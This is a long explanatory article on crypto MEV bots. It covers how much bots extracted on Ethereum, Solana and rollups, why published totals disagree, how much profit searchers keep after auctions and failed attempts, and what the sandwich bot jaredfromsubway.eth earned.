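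Sevim and Torres calculate these profits by subtracting the repaid debt and the transaction fees from the value of the collateral. Leaving out the cost of a flash loan and of selling the collateral inflates the profits, and selling costs may have been large on a day when prices were collapsing. The sample also includes only successful liquidations, so it leaves out bots that tried all day without completing one.

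Without a public mempool to watch, many bots on the three rollups guess when the next price update will come and send the same liquidation repeatedly, hoping one copy lands just after it. Sevim and Torres found this behaviour in 64 of 113 liquidators. The busiest liquidator on Arbitrum made 215 liquidations, and its 14,197 failed attempts were about 99% of the speculative transactions they traced to it. It paid $53,693 in transaction fees and still made $313,737, although it lost over $2,500 on one liquidation.

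A bot can improve its guesses by watching other chains. In 498 of 499 cases where Chainlink's prices on Optimism indicated that a loan on Arbitrum should be liquidated, its prices on Arbitrum indicated the same. The Optimism prices came first in about two thirds of those 498 cases, by 19 seconds on average. Sevim and Torres also simulated a bot that reacts to each new ETH price on Optimism by sending one transaction in every Arbitrum block for up to two minutes. It would have had a transaction in the same block as Arbitrum's own update 96.7% of the time, using about 100 transactions per attempt. The simulation doesn't show how often the bot would have beaten its rivals to the loan.

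On Arbitrum and Optimism, bots that did not guess made more per liquidation on average. The one that made $915,453 was among them.

### What a flash loan doesn't pay for

A flash loan can supply the money for a trade, provided the whole trade fits into one transaction. It can't pay for failed attempts, because a failed transaction cancels the loan but still incurs a gas fee. The owner of the busiest bot on Arbitrum needed ETH in its account to pay over 14,000 such fees. Sevim and Torres put the total at $53,693, but it was probably higher because they counted only attempts within ten blocks of a successful liquidation. On Ethereum, searchers can avoid most of these fees by submitting their transactions in bundles.

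The owner also has to pay for the bot before it earns anything. Aave describes liquidation as highly competitive and says success often requires custom software. Mistakes in that software can be expensive. In its developer documentation, Aave warns against leaving money in the contract that receives flash loans, because an attacker could use it.

Many profitable trades don't fit into one transaction. Half of a CEX-DEX arbitrage takes place on a centralized exchange, where no smart contract can trade on the bot's behalf. A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that borrows it, before the exchange could pay out, so the bot needs its own money in both places. The same is true of a bot that buys on one blockchain and sells on another.

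Even a flash loan that works perfectly gives a newcomer little advantage, because every rival can borrow too. In the example above, a firm that used its own 50,000 USDC would save the 25 USDC loan fee, but if it paid the builder the same share, it would keep only 8 USDC of that saving. Cheap loans let more bots compete for the same bonus, and the bots compete by reacting faster or offering the builder a larger share.

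## How much have MEV bots extracted?

MEV bots have extracted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, first on Ethereum and more recently on Solana as well. No count covers every chain, strategy and year, and some published totals measure trading volume, while others measure extracted value or net profit. For example, if a bot buys ETH for $100,000, sells it for $100,200, and pays $150 to the builder and $10 in gas, its trading volume is at least $100,000, its extracted value is $200 and its net profit is $40.

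### Ethereum

In 2019, Daian and colleagues estimated the total at $6 million, counting only the simplest kind of arbitrage. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* later counted sandwiches, arbitrage and liquidations between December 2018 and August 2021 and found $540.54 million, spread over 11,289 addresses. The 750,529 sandwich attacks accounted for $174.34 million of that, an average of about $232 each.

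Flashbots counted about $675 million in extracted MEV from January 2020 to the Merge in September 2022 on its public dashboard, MEV-Explore. (Mancino and Sevim credit this figure to *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum*, which only cites it as background.) The two counts overlap by 19 months and include many of the same trades, so adding them together would count those trades twice.

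Counts since the Merge are narrower. *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024) covers arbitrage that takes more than one transaction, from the Merge to the end of October 2023. It reports $132 billion in trading volume from this arbitrage, nearly 30% of the total on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges. For extracted value, Wu and colleagues estimate $233.8 million from CEX-DEX arbitrage over 19 months.

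Other researchers look at what builders pay proposers, because those payments appear on the blockchain. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) lists payments by the largest builders from 23 January 2024 to 16 April 2025. The top ten paid a total of about 232,000 ETH, or $580 million at the paper's price of $2,500 per ETH. This total is a poor measure of what bots extract, because it includes tips from ordinary users and leaves out whatever searchers and builders kept. Gas fees from sandwich attacks made up only about 9.6% of the payments.

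The figures for 2026 cover only short periods. Reldo (2026), a small data blog, counts 2,751 ETH (about $7 million) in payments to proposers in the week from 26 January to 1 February. More than half of that, 1,520 ETH, came on 31 January, compared with 100 to 200 ETH on a normal day. Reldo warns that relays and builders report these values themselves. The most recent figure for sandwich bots comes from *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, posted on the Flashbots forum on 7 April 2026. Its corrections to a popular dashboard imply that the bots extracted about $1.45 million in 30 days.

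### Solana

Jito runs an algorithm that searches all Solana transactions for atomic arbitrage, including those that bypass its bundle system. According to Helius' *Solana MEV Report*, the algorithm found 90,445,905 successful arbitrages over roughly the year 2024. They made $142.8 million, an average of $1.58 each.

A few arbitrages earned far more than the average. On 10 January 2024 a user spent $8.9 million on a joke currency called dogwifhat, although Solana's pools held only a few million dollars' worth in total. The price rose from $0.20 to $3. A bot bought about $72,000 worth of the token in one pool, sold it in another for $1.96 million, and paid a tip of $91,621. Its net profit was $1.79 million, more than a million times the average for an arbitrage.

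Sandwich bots on Solana seem to have made more than the arbitrage bots. Chris Chang and George Datskos of Ghostlogs analyzed 8.5 billion trades and estimated that sandwich bots took $370 million to $500 million between January 2024 and May 2025, according to Solana Compass's summary of their 2025 conference talk. The lower figure counts only gains in SOL, Solana's own currency. The upper figure adds gains in memecoins, converted into dollars. Memecoins are joke tokens, such as dogwifhat, whose prices can collapse within hours, so the lower figure is safer.

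Helius' data allow a rough check of the speakers' range. One sandwich program made $13.43 million from 1.55 million attacks in the 30 days to 5 January 2025, and Jito attributes nearly half of all sandwiches on Solana to it. If the rest were equally profitable, sandwich bots made about $27 million that month. At that rate they would make about $430 million in 16 months, which is within the range. But trading on Solana was close to a record that winter, so they probably made less in an average month.

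Helius also reports that Jito collected 3.75 million SOL in tips over the year. Most of this came from users who wanted to be first to buy a token or take some other opportunity. Many applications also pay tips just to get transactions through quickly.

### BNB Chain, Polygon and the rollups

Bots' earnings on BNB Chain, a low-fee blockchain linked to the exchange Binance, are much harder to estimate. Mancino and Sevim's survey gives no total. One study it describes compared the exchange PancakeSwap on BNB Chain with QuickSwap on Polygon for a month and found many price gaps that nobody had exploited. These gaps show what bots could have earned rather than what they extracted.

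A 2023 study of Polygon found $213 million of extracted value in 7.7 million transactions. *Slow and Steady* (Avarikioti, Karakostas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single transaction accounts for $165 million of this, leaving $48 million for the rest. The largest arbitrage it reports for Ethereum, where far more money changes hands, is $9.18 million, so the $165 million figure may well be a pricing error.

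The same study found only $250,000 on Arbitrum and $120,000 on Optimism. Both figures predate 2024, and bots have since become far more active on rollups. Arbitrage between chains has also been small so far, making $8.65 million in net profit in the year to August 2024.

### The main estimates

| Source | Chain and period | Figure | Strategies | Method | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
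| Daian and colleagues | Ethereum, to 2019 | $6 million | Simplest atomic arbitrage | Search of on-chain trades | Extracted value |
| *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* | Ethereum, Dec 2018 – Aug 2021 | $540.54 million | Sandwiches, arbitrage, liquidations | Rules applied to six exchanges and three lenders | Extracted value, reported as profit |
| Flashbots | Ethereum, Jan 2020 – Sept 2022 | $675 million | Atomic arbitrage, liquidations | Sender's balance before and after each transaction | Extracted value plus gas for failed attempts |
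| *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* | Ethereum, Sept 2022 – Oct 2023 | $132 billion | Arbitrage across several transactions, mainly CEX-DEX | Rules applied to the on-chain half | Trading volume |
| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum, Aug 2023 – March 2025 | $233.8 million | CEX-DEX arbitrage by 19 searchers | Estimate from the on-chain half | Extracted value |
| Mizrach and Yoshida | Ethereum, Jan 2024 – April 2025 | 232,000 ETH | All, plus ordinary tips | Sum for the ten largest builders | Payments to proposers |
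| Reldo | Ethereum, 26 Jan – 1 Feb 2026 | 2,751 ETH | All, plus ordinary tips | Reports from relays and builders | Payments to proposers |
| *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* | Ethereum, 30 days in early 2026 | $1.45 million | Sandwiches | Dashboard total with three trades corrected | Extracted value |
| Helius | Solana, about 2024 | $142.8 million | Atomic arbitrage | Jito's search of all transactions | Profit; unclear whether before or after tips |
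| Solana Compass | Solana, Jan 2024 – May 2025 | $370–500 million | Sandwiches | Ghostlogs' search of 8.5 billion trades | Extracted value |
| Avarikioti and colleagues | Polygon, to 2023 | $213 million | Detected MEV transactions | Figures from an earlier study | Extracted value |
| Avarikioti and colleagues | Arbitrum, to 2023 | $250,000 | Detected MEV transactions | Same study | Extracted value |
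| Avarikioti and colleagues | Optimism, to 2023 | $120,000 | Detected MEV transactions | Same study | Extracted value |

### Why the totals disagree

Every count leaves out some strategies. Flashbots' dashboard covered ten protocols and only trades that fit into one transaction, so it missed sandwiches and CEX-DEX arbitrage. Flashbots suspected that its numbers for early 2020 were especially low, because most MEV then came from exchanges it did not cover.

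CEX-DEX arbitrage is the largest gap in estimates of MEV extraction, because half of each trade happens on a centralized exchange that doesn't publish who traded. Researchers see only the on-chain half, which looks like any other purchase or sale, so they have to guess which trades belong to arbitrageurs and what prices those arbitrageurs got on the centralized exchange.

Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, show how much depends on those guesses. They studied trading in the second half of September 2025 in one large Uniswap v2 pool for ETH and USDT, another dollar token. Under the usual rules, about $1.97 million of the pool's $6.44 million in daily volume counted as CEX-DEX arbitrage, about $90,000 as sandwiches and about $45,000 as atomic arbitrage.

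Ladóczki and colleagues estimated CEX-DEX profit in this pool by modelling how the price of ETH moves. The price sometimes jumps, as on 9 December 2024, when it went from $3,542 to $3,640 within one second on Binance. With such jumps added to the model, the estimate was $1,454 a day, up from $48 under the standard model, in which the price moves only in small steps. The figures for sandwiches and atomic arbitrage were $414 and $136 a day.

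The new model also predicts almost twice as much arbitrage volume as the usual rules detect. Ladóczki and colleagues conclude that hidden arbitrageurs make many of the trades the rules leave out, though the model could also overestimate the volume. Volume is a poor guide to profit. In this model, the arbitrageurs earn about 39 cents for every $1,000 they trade.

Detection programs can miss a trade even when all of it is on the blockchain. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* describes an arbitrage that earlier programs missed because it used a flash loan and its swaps ran in an unexpected order. Those programs also missed a sandwich with three attacking transactions because they looked for exactly two. The paper's method adds up what a trader gained and lost in each token and checks whether the gains cover the losses. It found 16.4% more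 arbitrages than earlier methods but only 1.2% more sandwiches.

The share of "wide" sandwiches on Solana rose from about 1% to 30% within months, according to the Ghostlogs talk. In these, the bot's two trades are further apart, so a program that looks for three neighbouring transactions would miss them.

Estimates also differ in how they treat failed attempts. Flashbots counts the gas fees from these attempts as extracted value because the money went to miners. In the three-pool arbitrage described earlier, the winner extracted 16.7 ETH and a losing bidder paid 1.18 ETH in fees, so Flashbots' total would be 17.88 ETH. At the time of the talk, Ghostlogs had not yet subtracted the cost of failed transactions from its profit figures. The choice matters most on rollups, where bots send many speculative transactions.

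Double counting can also inflate a total. An early version of Flashbots' dashboard mistook some sandwiches for arbitrage. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* avoids one form of double counting by matching each sandwich's first trade with only one closing trade. Adding builders' payments to searchers' extracted value would be a larger error, since much of it is the same money. If a bot extracts $100 and pays the builder $90, and the builder passes $85 to the proposer, the total is still $100.

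"Profit" can mean different amounts in different sources. In Flashbots' data on sandwiches, it means the difference in dollar value between the tokens that went in and the tokens that came out, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question About Profit Calculation for Sandwich Attacks in Flashbots Data Browser*. This figure does not subtract the payment to the builder.

Finally, estimating the total means converting thousands of different tokens into dollars. Flashbots used the price on Uniswap without checking whether a bot could sell all its tokens at that price. This makes little difference for ETH or USDC, but it can add profits that never existed to the estimate when almost nobody trades the token.

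### Three trades worth $4.7 million

EigenPhi, a firm that tracks MEV, runs a widely used dashboard of sandwich attacks. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that in spring 2026 the dashboard showed a profit of $4.749 million over the previous 30 days and costs of only $1.404 million. The paper questions these figures because sandwich bots usually have to pay most of their gains to builders and proposers.

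Three attacks accounted for $4.70 million of the profit, about 99%, and cost $7.05 in total. All the victims had sent their orders to the public mempool, where any bot could see them, so the low cost can't be explained by a leaked private order, which could have left a bot with no rivals.

The attack of 11 March 2026, which involved the token NeuralSwap Protocol (NSWP), is an example of what had gone wrong. Its displayed profit was $1.79 million, at a time when ETH cost $2,083.54.

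1. The bot spent 9.6481 ETH, about $20,100, on NSWP. The blockchain's log shows a purchase of 74,009 tokens.
2. The victim spent $1.44 and received 0.00000058 NSWP, which was worth practically nothing. At that price, a whole token would have cost about $2.5 million, so the bot must have bought almost all the NSWP in the pool.
3. The bot sold 7,400 NSWP for 9.6487 ETH. It gained 0.000585 ETH, or $1.22, and paid $1.22 in gas.

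The bot made no money, but EigenPhi's software subtracted 7,400 tokens from 74,009 and counted the bot as still owning about 66,600 NSWP, which it then had to price.

NSWP's contract takes a 90% fee on every trade, so only 740 of the 7,400 tokens the bot sold reached the pool. The bot received roughly $20,100, or about $27 for each of those 740 tokens. At that price, 66,600 tokens would be worth about $1.8 million.

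The bot didn't own those tokens, because the same 90% fee had left it with only about 7,400 of the 74,009 it bought, and it sold nearly all of them in step 3. Even if it had kept the rest, it could not have sold them for anywhere near $27 each, because the pool had almost no ETH left after the bot took back what it had put in.

The other two cases are similar:

- On 10 March, a bot sold about a ten-billionth of a token called COW for 50 cents, which implies a price of $5 billion per token. The software applied that price to the 0.000473 COW that the bot had left and displayed a profit of $2.36 million. Uniswap valued those tokens at less than one cent. The two victims had lost at most $113 together.
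- On 9 March, a bot spent 270 ETH, about $544,000, on 15 trillion units of URS Virtual Currency and sold nearly all of them again right after the victim's $4.03 purchase. The software missed most of that sale, so it counted the tokens as $545,000 of profit. The bot had actually made 19 cents.

Correcting the three trades lowers the average profit from about $76 per attack to under $1. Victims' average loss falls less steeply, from about $98 to $22 per trade, because the three trades made up 78% of the displayed losses. Almost all of the remaining $1.45 million or so of extracted value went to fees and payments to builders and proposers. This fits Adadurov and colleagues' finding that sandwich bots spend over 95% of their gains on bids.

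The correction covers only three trades, and smaller errors may remain in the other attacks. It also casts doubt on older figures. The blockchain data company Arkham (2024) cites EigenPhi for sandwich profits of $1.2 million in the 30 days to May 2024. Profits would appear to have risen fourfold in two years using the uncorrected figure of $4.749 million, but to have fallen by about 96% using the corrected figure of about $50,000. One can't tell how much profits really changed without checking the largest trades of 2024 in the same way.

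Medians are safer, since a few absurd prices hardly affect them. Avarikioti and colleagues drew random samples of 35,000 sandwiches and 35,000 arbitrages from Flashbots' data for January 2022 to June 2023. The median was $92 for a sandwich and $318 for an arbitrage, although the largest ran into millions. But a median doesn't show how much the bots extracted in total, which depends heavily on those large trades.

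### A defensible range

The main totals are closer together when converted to yearly rates. The total in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* works out to about $200 million a year, and Flashbots' count to about $250 million. Wu and colleagues' figure for CEX-DEX arbitrage alone is about $150 million a year. On Solana, arbitrage made $143 million in a year, and sandwich attacks brought in $280 million to $375 million a year.

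Bots probably extracted $150 million to $500 million a year on Ethereum from 2020 to early 2025, and about as much on Solana in 2024 and early 2025. The lower end is roughly what bots made from one major strategy alone. The upper end allows for other strategies, whose totals can't simply be added because researchers calculated them differently. Single years may fall outside the range, especially 2020, when on-chain trading was only beginning to grow.

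The range excludes BNB Chain, Polygon, the rollups, and any CEX-DEX arbitrage that researchers failed to recognize. It also excludes 2026, because a week of data on payments and a month of data on sandwich attacks are too little to support an estimate. Most importantly, the range covers extracted value before searchers paid builders.

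## How much of the money do the bots keep?

Adadurov and colleagues found that searchers kept about 40% of the extracted value in a sample of 2.2 million Ethereum trades, and builders got the other 60%. On the rollups Base and Optimism, about three quarters of bots made no profit after paying for their failed attempts. Both figures are before staff and server costs.

How much a bot keeps depends mainly on how it competes with other bots for the same trade. Bots have bid against each other in public and in secret, raced to arrive first, and flooded blockchains with duplicate attempts.

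### Open bidding

In the priority gas auctions of 2019 and 2020, a bot could watch its rivals' bids and raise its own. In theory, the bidding stops once the price passes what the trade is worth to the second-highest bidder. The winner's profit is then roughly the difference between what the trade is worth to it and to its closest rival, so two equally good bots that find the same trade have little to gain.

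Losing bidders also paid. In Flashbots' example of an arbitrage across three pools, the winner and the losing bidder together kept about 3.5 of the 16.7 ETH extracted, or 21%.

Hardly any successful searchers on Ethereum now compete through the public mempool. *There Will Be Spam* examined about 1.7 million successful arbitrages and liquidations between September 2023 and July 2025, and found that bots sent only 20,724 of them, or 1.2%, through the public mempool. The same bots publicly broadcast over 24 million transactions in that period, but only 17% reached a block.

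### Sealed bids

A bot that sends a bundle to a builder can't see its rivals' bids, and it pays only if it wins. If it offers everything the trade will yield, it makes no profit. If it offers too little, it will probably lose. This is a first-price sealed-bid auction, for which economists worked out the best bid long ago. Adadurov and colleagues give the formula for a trade worth v to the bot, with n bidders in total:

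β(v) = E[Y | Y < v] = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ dy / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹.

Y is the highest value that any rival puts on the trade, and F(y) is the chance that a single rival values it below y. The bot should bid what it expects Y to be, assuming that every rival values the trade less than the bot does. This assumption is safe because if a rival values the trade more, the bot will lose the auction and pay nothing.

Suppose two bots bid for the same trade, which is worth more to the bot that finds the better route. Its value to each bot is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. One bot finds a route worth $100. If the rival's value is below $100, it is $50 on average, so the bot bids $50. The rival also bids half of its own value, so a $50 bid wins half the time and earns $25 on average. Bidding $40 would leave the bot more profit when it wins, but it would win only 40% of the time and earn $24 on average,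 the same as if it bid $60.

With four rivals, the highest rival value below $100 averages $80, and with nineteen it averages $95. In general, with n − 1 rivals, the bot bids (n − 1)/n of its value.

| Bidders | Bid on a $100 trade | Kept by the winner | Each bot's average profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | 50% | $33.33 |
| 5 | $80 | 20% | $6.67 |
| 20 | $95 | 5% | $0.48 |

The last column covers trades of every value from $0 to $200 and includes the auctions the bot loses. Going from two bidders to 20 cuts the winner's margin by a factor of 10, but cuts each bot's average profit by a factor of 70, because each bot also wins less often.

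In practice, the bots' values are correlated because all searchers read the same pool balances. When a bot finds an unusually good trade, its rivals have probably found it too, so it should bid more than the formula gives. The number of rivals is also unknown, so a bot must estimate it from past auctions, which Seoev and colleagues have trained software to do.

### Who kept what on Ethereum

Adadurov and colleagues' data cover $168.5 million in extracted value from September 2024 to August 2025. On average, the bots paid the builder 95% of the extracted value for sandwiches, 76% for backruns, 68% for liquidations and 67% for other arbitrage.

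These averages give a $3 trade the same weight as a $3 million trade. If a searcher pays 90% of a $10 trade and 10% of a $10,000 trade, its average payment is 50%, but the builder receives only about 10% of the money. A second paper by the same team, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, reports the payments in dollars. They add up to $101.3 million, which leaves about $67 million for the searchers. Dividing each kind of trade's payments by its extracted value gives the builders' share of the money:

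| Type | Trades | Extracted | Median trade | Average payment per trade | Builders' share of the money | Kept by searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 890,967 | $66.5m | $3.01 | 95% | 87% | $8.7m |
| Arbitrage | 915,194 | $52.6m | $3.15 | 67% | 35% | $34.3m |
| Backrun | 405,701 | $28.2m | $2.28 | 76% | 65% | $9.9m |
| Liquidation | 4,759 | $21.2m | $157.30 | 68% | 33% | $14.2m |
| All | 2,216,621 | $168.5m | $3.01 | 79% | 60% | $67.2m |

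Sandwich bots pay the most because their trade is the easiest to copy. Anyone can see the victim's order in the public mempool, and many bots can exploit it. Adadurov and colleagues suggest that arbitrage and liquidations require more specialized or faster systems, so fewer searchers compete for them. They guess that a typical sandwich attracts 10 to 20 serious bidders, while a liquidation or an arbitrage attracts two to five.

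Searchers kept about two thirds of the money from arbitrage and liquidations, but a newcomer shouldn't expect that margin. In the second paper, the average share of arbitrage profit paid to builders rises with the size of the trade, from about 45% for the smallest fifth to about 75% for the largest. Builders' overall share could be as low as 35% only if a few enormous trades paid them very little. Such trades may have been too unusual for other bots to find in time. Some may also be pricing errors like those in EigenPhi's sandwich dashboard, since a false profit of $1 million makes the builder's share look tiny. Neither paper mentions checking for such errors.

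The averages also have problems. For trades sent to Titan, one of the two largest builders, the standard deviation of the payment was about 1,010 percentage points, which is possible only if some searchers paid many times what they extracted or if the data contain errors.

Most trades are tiny. The median was worth $3.01, of which a searcher paying the average 79% would keep 63 cents. The mean was $76, because the top 1% of trades accounted for 68% of the value and the top 10% for 90%. The remaining 90% of trades, about two million, averaged about $8 each. A searcher who is slightly too slow for the biggest trades can therefore win thousands of auctions and still earn very little. The second paper finds that a few searchers extracted most of the value in every category.

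The first paper describes its data both as the libmev dataset and as the records of Blink, Merkle and MEV Blocker, three services that auction access to users' transactions, so it's unclear how much of the market the sample covers. The sample doesn't include CEX-DEX arbitrage, in which a searcher's margin depends partly on its ties to builders. All six authors work at nuconstruct, a company in this market, and the first paper ends with advice to builders and other auctioneers on how to collect more from searchers.

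That advice is to switch to an ascending auction or a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders then have no reason to offer less than the trade is worth to them. Adadurov and colleagues estimate that builders would have collected $10 million to $18 million more over the year, out of the searchers' $67 million, and call this an upper bound.

The estimate is probably too high even for an upper bound. The model uses the spread in value across different trades as the spread in different bots' values for the same trade. This exaggerates how much the bots' values differ, which increases the share the winner keeps. In the model's main case, with five bidders, the builder collects an average of $51 from trades worth about $270 to the winner, or 19%. Actual builders collected 60%, so they had less to gain from a new kind of auction than the model implies.

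### Builders who could copy the trade

Sealed bids hide a searcher's trade from rivals but not from the builder, which has to simulate the bundle. A dishonest builder could discard the bundle and make the same trade itself. The second paper calculates how searchers should respond. Suppose an arbitrage is worth $100 and a builder who copied it could get $74. If the searcher offers only $60, the builder earns more by copying the trade. Offering $74 removes that incentive but leaves the searcher with $26, even if it has no serious rivals.

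Adadurov and colleagues estimate that builders could have gained $49.4 million over the year by copying searchers' trades whenever it was profitable, half of it from arbitrage. They don't show that any builder did this. They inferred from the bids on the largest trades how much a builder could copy, assuming that searchers had set those bids to deter copying, but ordinary competition could have produced the same bids. A searcher can avoid the risk of being copied by merging with a builder.

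### Why sandwich bots on Solana paid less

Sandwich bots on Solana reportedly paid only 5 to 15% of their gains in tips. Under the auction formula, even one equally good rival should push a bot's bid up to about half the value, so these bots probably had no rival for most of their victims.

The likely reason is that few bots can see the victims' orders. Solana has no public mempool and sends transactions directly to the current block producer (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026, *Blockspace Under Pressure*). A bot can sandwich an order only if the producer, or someone else who handles the order on the way, lets the bot see it first. Jito found that a single program carried out nearly half of all sandwiches on Solana, which fits this explanation.

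Bots that pay low tips may still spend some of the remaining money on access to users' orders, and those payments may never appear on the blockchain.

Arbitrage on Solana can be very profitable for a different reason. The bot that made $1.79 million from the dogwifhat purchase paid about 5% of the extracted value as a tip. Anyone could exploit the price gap, but bots had only a moment to notice it and decide how much to bid. However, one extraordinary trade is weak evidence of the usual margin.

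### Speed races

On a rollup that runs transactions in order of arrival, the fastest bot gets the trade and a higher bid doesn't help. Searchers therefore spend money on faster code and servers close to the sequencer instead of paying a builder. These costs don't appear on the blockchain, so on-chain data overstates the profits from these trades.

Arbitrum worked this way until April 2025, with a new block roughly every 250 milliseconds. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, found that 52.6% of arbitrage attempts there led to a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum. Several of Arbitrum's largest bots calculated their trades in advance, as Ethereum bots do, but failed about half the time, probably because their transactions arrived too late.

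Bots sometimes send several copies of a transaction, hoping that one will arrive before the competition. *When Priority Fails* (2025) studied failed transactions on five rollups, including Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, and found that bots rarely paid extra for priority, even where they could, and sent duplicates instead. On Arbitrum and ZKsync, another fast rollup, failures clustered at the very start of each block. The paper also shows that a bot trading against a centralized exchange may do best to split a large trade into several small ones, because large swaps are more likely to fail and splitting may let the bot complete at least part of the trade.

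On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, an auction for a head start. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and can send its transactions through an express lane. Wang and colleagues report that Capponi and Zhu found Timeboost reduced duplicate transactions and turned some of the money bots had wasted on them into revenue for Arbitrum.

### Spam races

On Base and Optimism, bots that search for a trade while their transaction runs usually find none. Wang and colleagues say Umbra Research first described this kind of search on Solana. It became common on the rollups after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made transactions there much cheaper.

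The reason is that a failed attempt costs much less on Base than on Ethereum. After the upgrade, arbitrage bots on Base paid a median of 0.0061 gwei per unit of gas, according to Solmaz and colleagues. At that price, a failed attempt that uses 200,000 units of gas costs about a third of a cent if ETH is worth $2,500. The same attempt on Ethereum, at 12 gwei, would cost $6.

A bot can fail hundreds of times for each success. In Solmaz and colleagues' data, the largest arbitrage bot on Base sent over 23 million transactions and traded in 60,315 of them, or about one in 384. A bot on Optimism sent identical instructions nearly eight million times and made 8,251 trades.

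Low fees for failed attempts help every bot equally, so competition can erase the profit. Wang and colleagues model a market that any bot can enter. Suppose opportunities worth $10 appear in each block, every attempt has the same chance of catching them, and an attempt costs one cent. If bots send 500 attempts, they spend $5 to win $10, so they have reason to send more. They stop at about 1,000, when the fees total $10. If the fee rises to 10 cents, they stop at about 100 and still make nothing on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bots with better software or faster connections could stay profitable, but their model leaves these differences out.

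The results in *There Will Be Spam* are close to this prediction. It treats a bot's transaction as a failure if it changed nothing on the blockchain except to pay fees, and compares bots' profits with and without the cost of these failures:

| | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 72% | 4.8% | 2% |
| Bots in profit, ignoring failures | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| Bots in profit, including failures | about 72% | 24% | 28% |

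Ethereum's bots lose little to failed attempts because builders usually drop a bundle that would fail. On Base, the 8,813 bots that searched for arbitrage purely by trial and error made about 8.5 million successful trades but still lost 28 ETH in total. The 2,132 such bots on Optimism lost 31 ETH.

The bots that did well mostly combined calculation with guessing. Typically, such a bot calculates a trade on its own computer before sending the transaction. When the transaction runs, the bot's contract checks the pools again, enlarges the trade if the price gap has grown, and cancels it if the gap has shrunk. On Base, one of the busiest rollups, all the bots together made 2,808 ETH from arbitrage and liquidations over 23 months, or about $7 million at $2,500 per ETH. The 673 bots that combined the two methods made 2,215 ETH, which is 79% of the profit, though they were only 6% of the bots.

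Even these results overstate how well the bots do, because *There Will Be Spam* identifies bots by their successful trades and so leaves out any bot that paid for attempts and never succeeded.

### Raising the price of failure

The many failed attempts also use up space that rollups had meant for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues found that the gas used by spam on Base grew 184-fold between March 2024 and its peak in June 2025, while all other gas use grew about 11-fold.

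Base reduced its capacity in June 2025 and introduced a minimum gas price in December. Spam fell by 40% when the minimum took effect and by another 55% after the first increase. Other activity grew both times, which suggests that ordinary users barely noticed the fee. Spam rebounded after the next two increases, perhaps because volatile prices created more arbitrage, but from March to June 2026 it mostly used less than 10% of all gas, down from over half at times in early 2025.

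Arbitrum, which had charged a higher minimum fee all along, doubled it in January 2026. Over the following 90 days, spam's share of gas there fell only from 21.5% to 20%, partly because three new bot contracts produced 45% of Arbitrum's spam in February. Two of them ran identical code from the same owner and stopped on the same day, less than three weeks after starting.

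## What did the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth earn?

The best-known sandwich bot on Ethereum, jaredfromsubway.eth, probably made between $3.5 million and $6.3 million in its first ten weeks, after paying about $34 million in fees. At least two news sites swapped the profit and fee figures and reported that it had made $34 million. Its profit since then is much less certain, but its margins seem to have shrunk.

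The name is a readable label that the bot's owner registered for an Ethereum address. It refers to Jared Fogle, a former spokesman for the sandwich chain Subway who is in prison for sex crimes.

### The memecoin boom of 2023

The bot started on 27 February 2023, according to an EigenPhi report reprinted by CoinMarketCap. It made about $460,000 after fees in its first seven weeks. Then traders rushed into memecoins, especially PEPE, which launched on 14 April, and the bot made $2.7 million in one week.

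A trader quoted by Unchained attributed the bot's sudden success to the many newcomers who didn't know how to limit slippage. Buyers who don't limit slippage accept almost any price, which makes them ideal targets for a sandwich bot.

On 18 April an on-chain researcher, sealaunch.xyz, reported that the bot had used 7% of all gas on Ethereum in 24 hours and paid 455 ETH, about $950,000, for it. CryptoSlate's *MEV bot responsible for 7% of total gas on Ethereum network* gives higher figures, 7.26% and 560 ETH, probably for a different 24 hours. The bot was paying more for gas than the rollups Arbitrum and Optimism. That week, over 60% of Ethereum's blocks contained at least one of its transactions.

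EigenPhi attributes part of the bot's lead to the number of tokens it owned. By 25 April it had used about 7,082 different tokens in its attacks, and at its peak it held more than 800 at once, far more than the second-ranked sandwich bot. A bot that already owns a token can attack people selling it as well as people buying it. The bot also sometimes kept part of what it bought in an attack, as it did with PEPE, to profit if the price rose further.

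### Which number was the profit?

The bot's revenue up to 8 May 2023 is hardly in dispute, but published accounts of its profit differ by a factor of almost ten:

| Account | Revenue | Fees | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenPhi's report, in CoinMarketCap's reprint | $40.65m | $34.35m | $6.3m |
| The Block | $40m | $6m | $34m |
| The Daily Hodl | $40.6m | not given | $34.35m |
| Yannick, a rival searcher | not given | not given | $3.5–4.5m |

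The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months* (2023) and The Daily Hodl (2023) both cite EigenPhi but report its figure for gas fees as the bot's profit. The mistake is easy to miss because gas fees and profit, $34.35 million and $6.3 million in either order, add up to the same revenue of $40.65 million.

EigenPhi's own version is correct. The wording of its report supports this, and so do independent figures from sealaunch.xyz. They show that the bot had already spent over 3,720 ETH, or about $7 million, on gas by 18 April, so it can't have spent only $6 million by 8 May. To reach EigenPhi's $34.35 million, it would have had to spend almost $1.4 million a day for the next three weeks. That is somewhat more than it was spending on 18 April, but plausible, because the boom continued. By EigenPhi's count, about half of the bot's $6.3 million profit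 came after 24 April.

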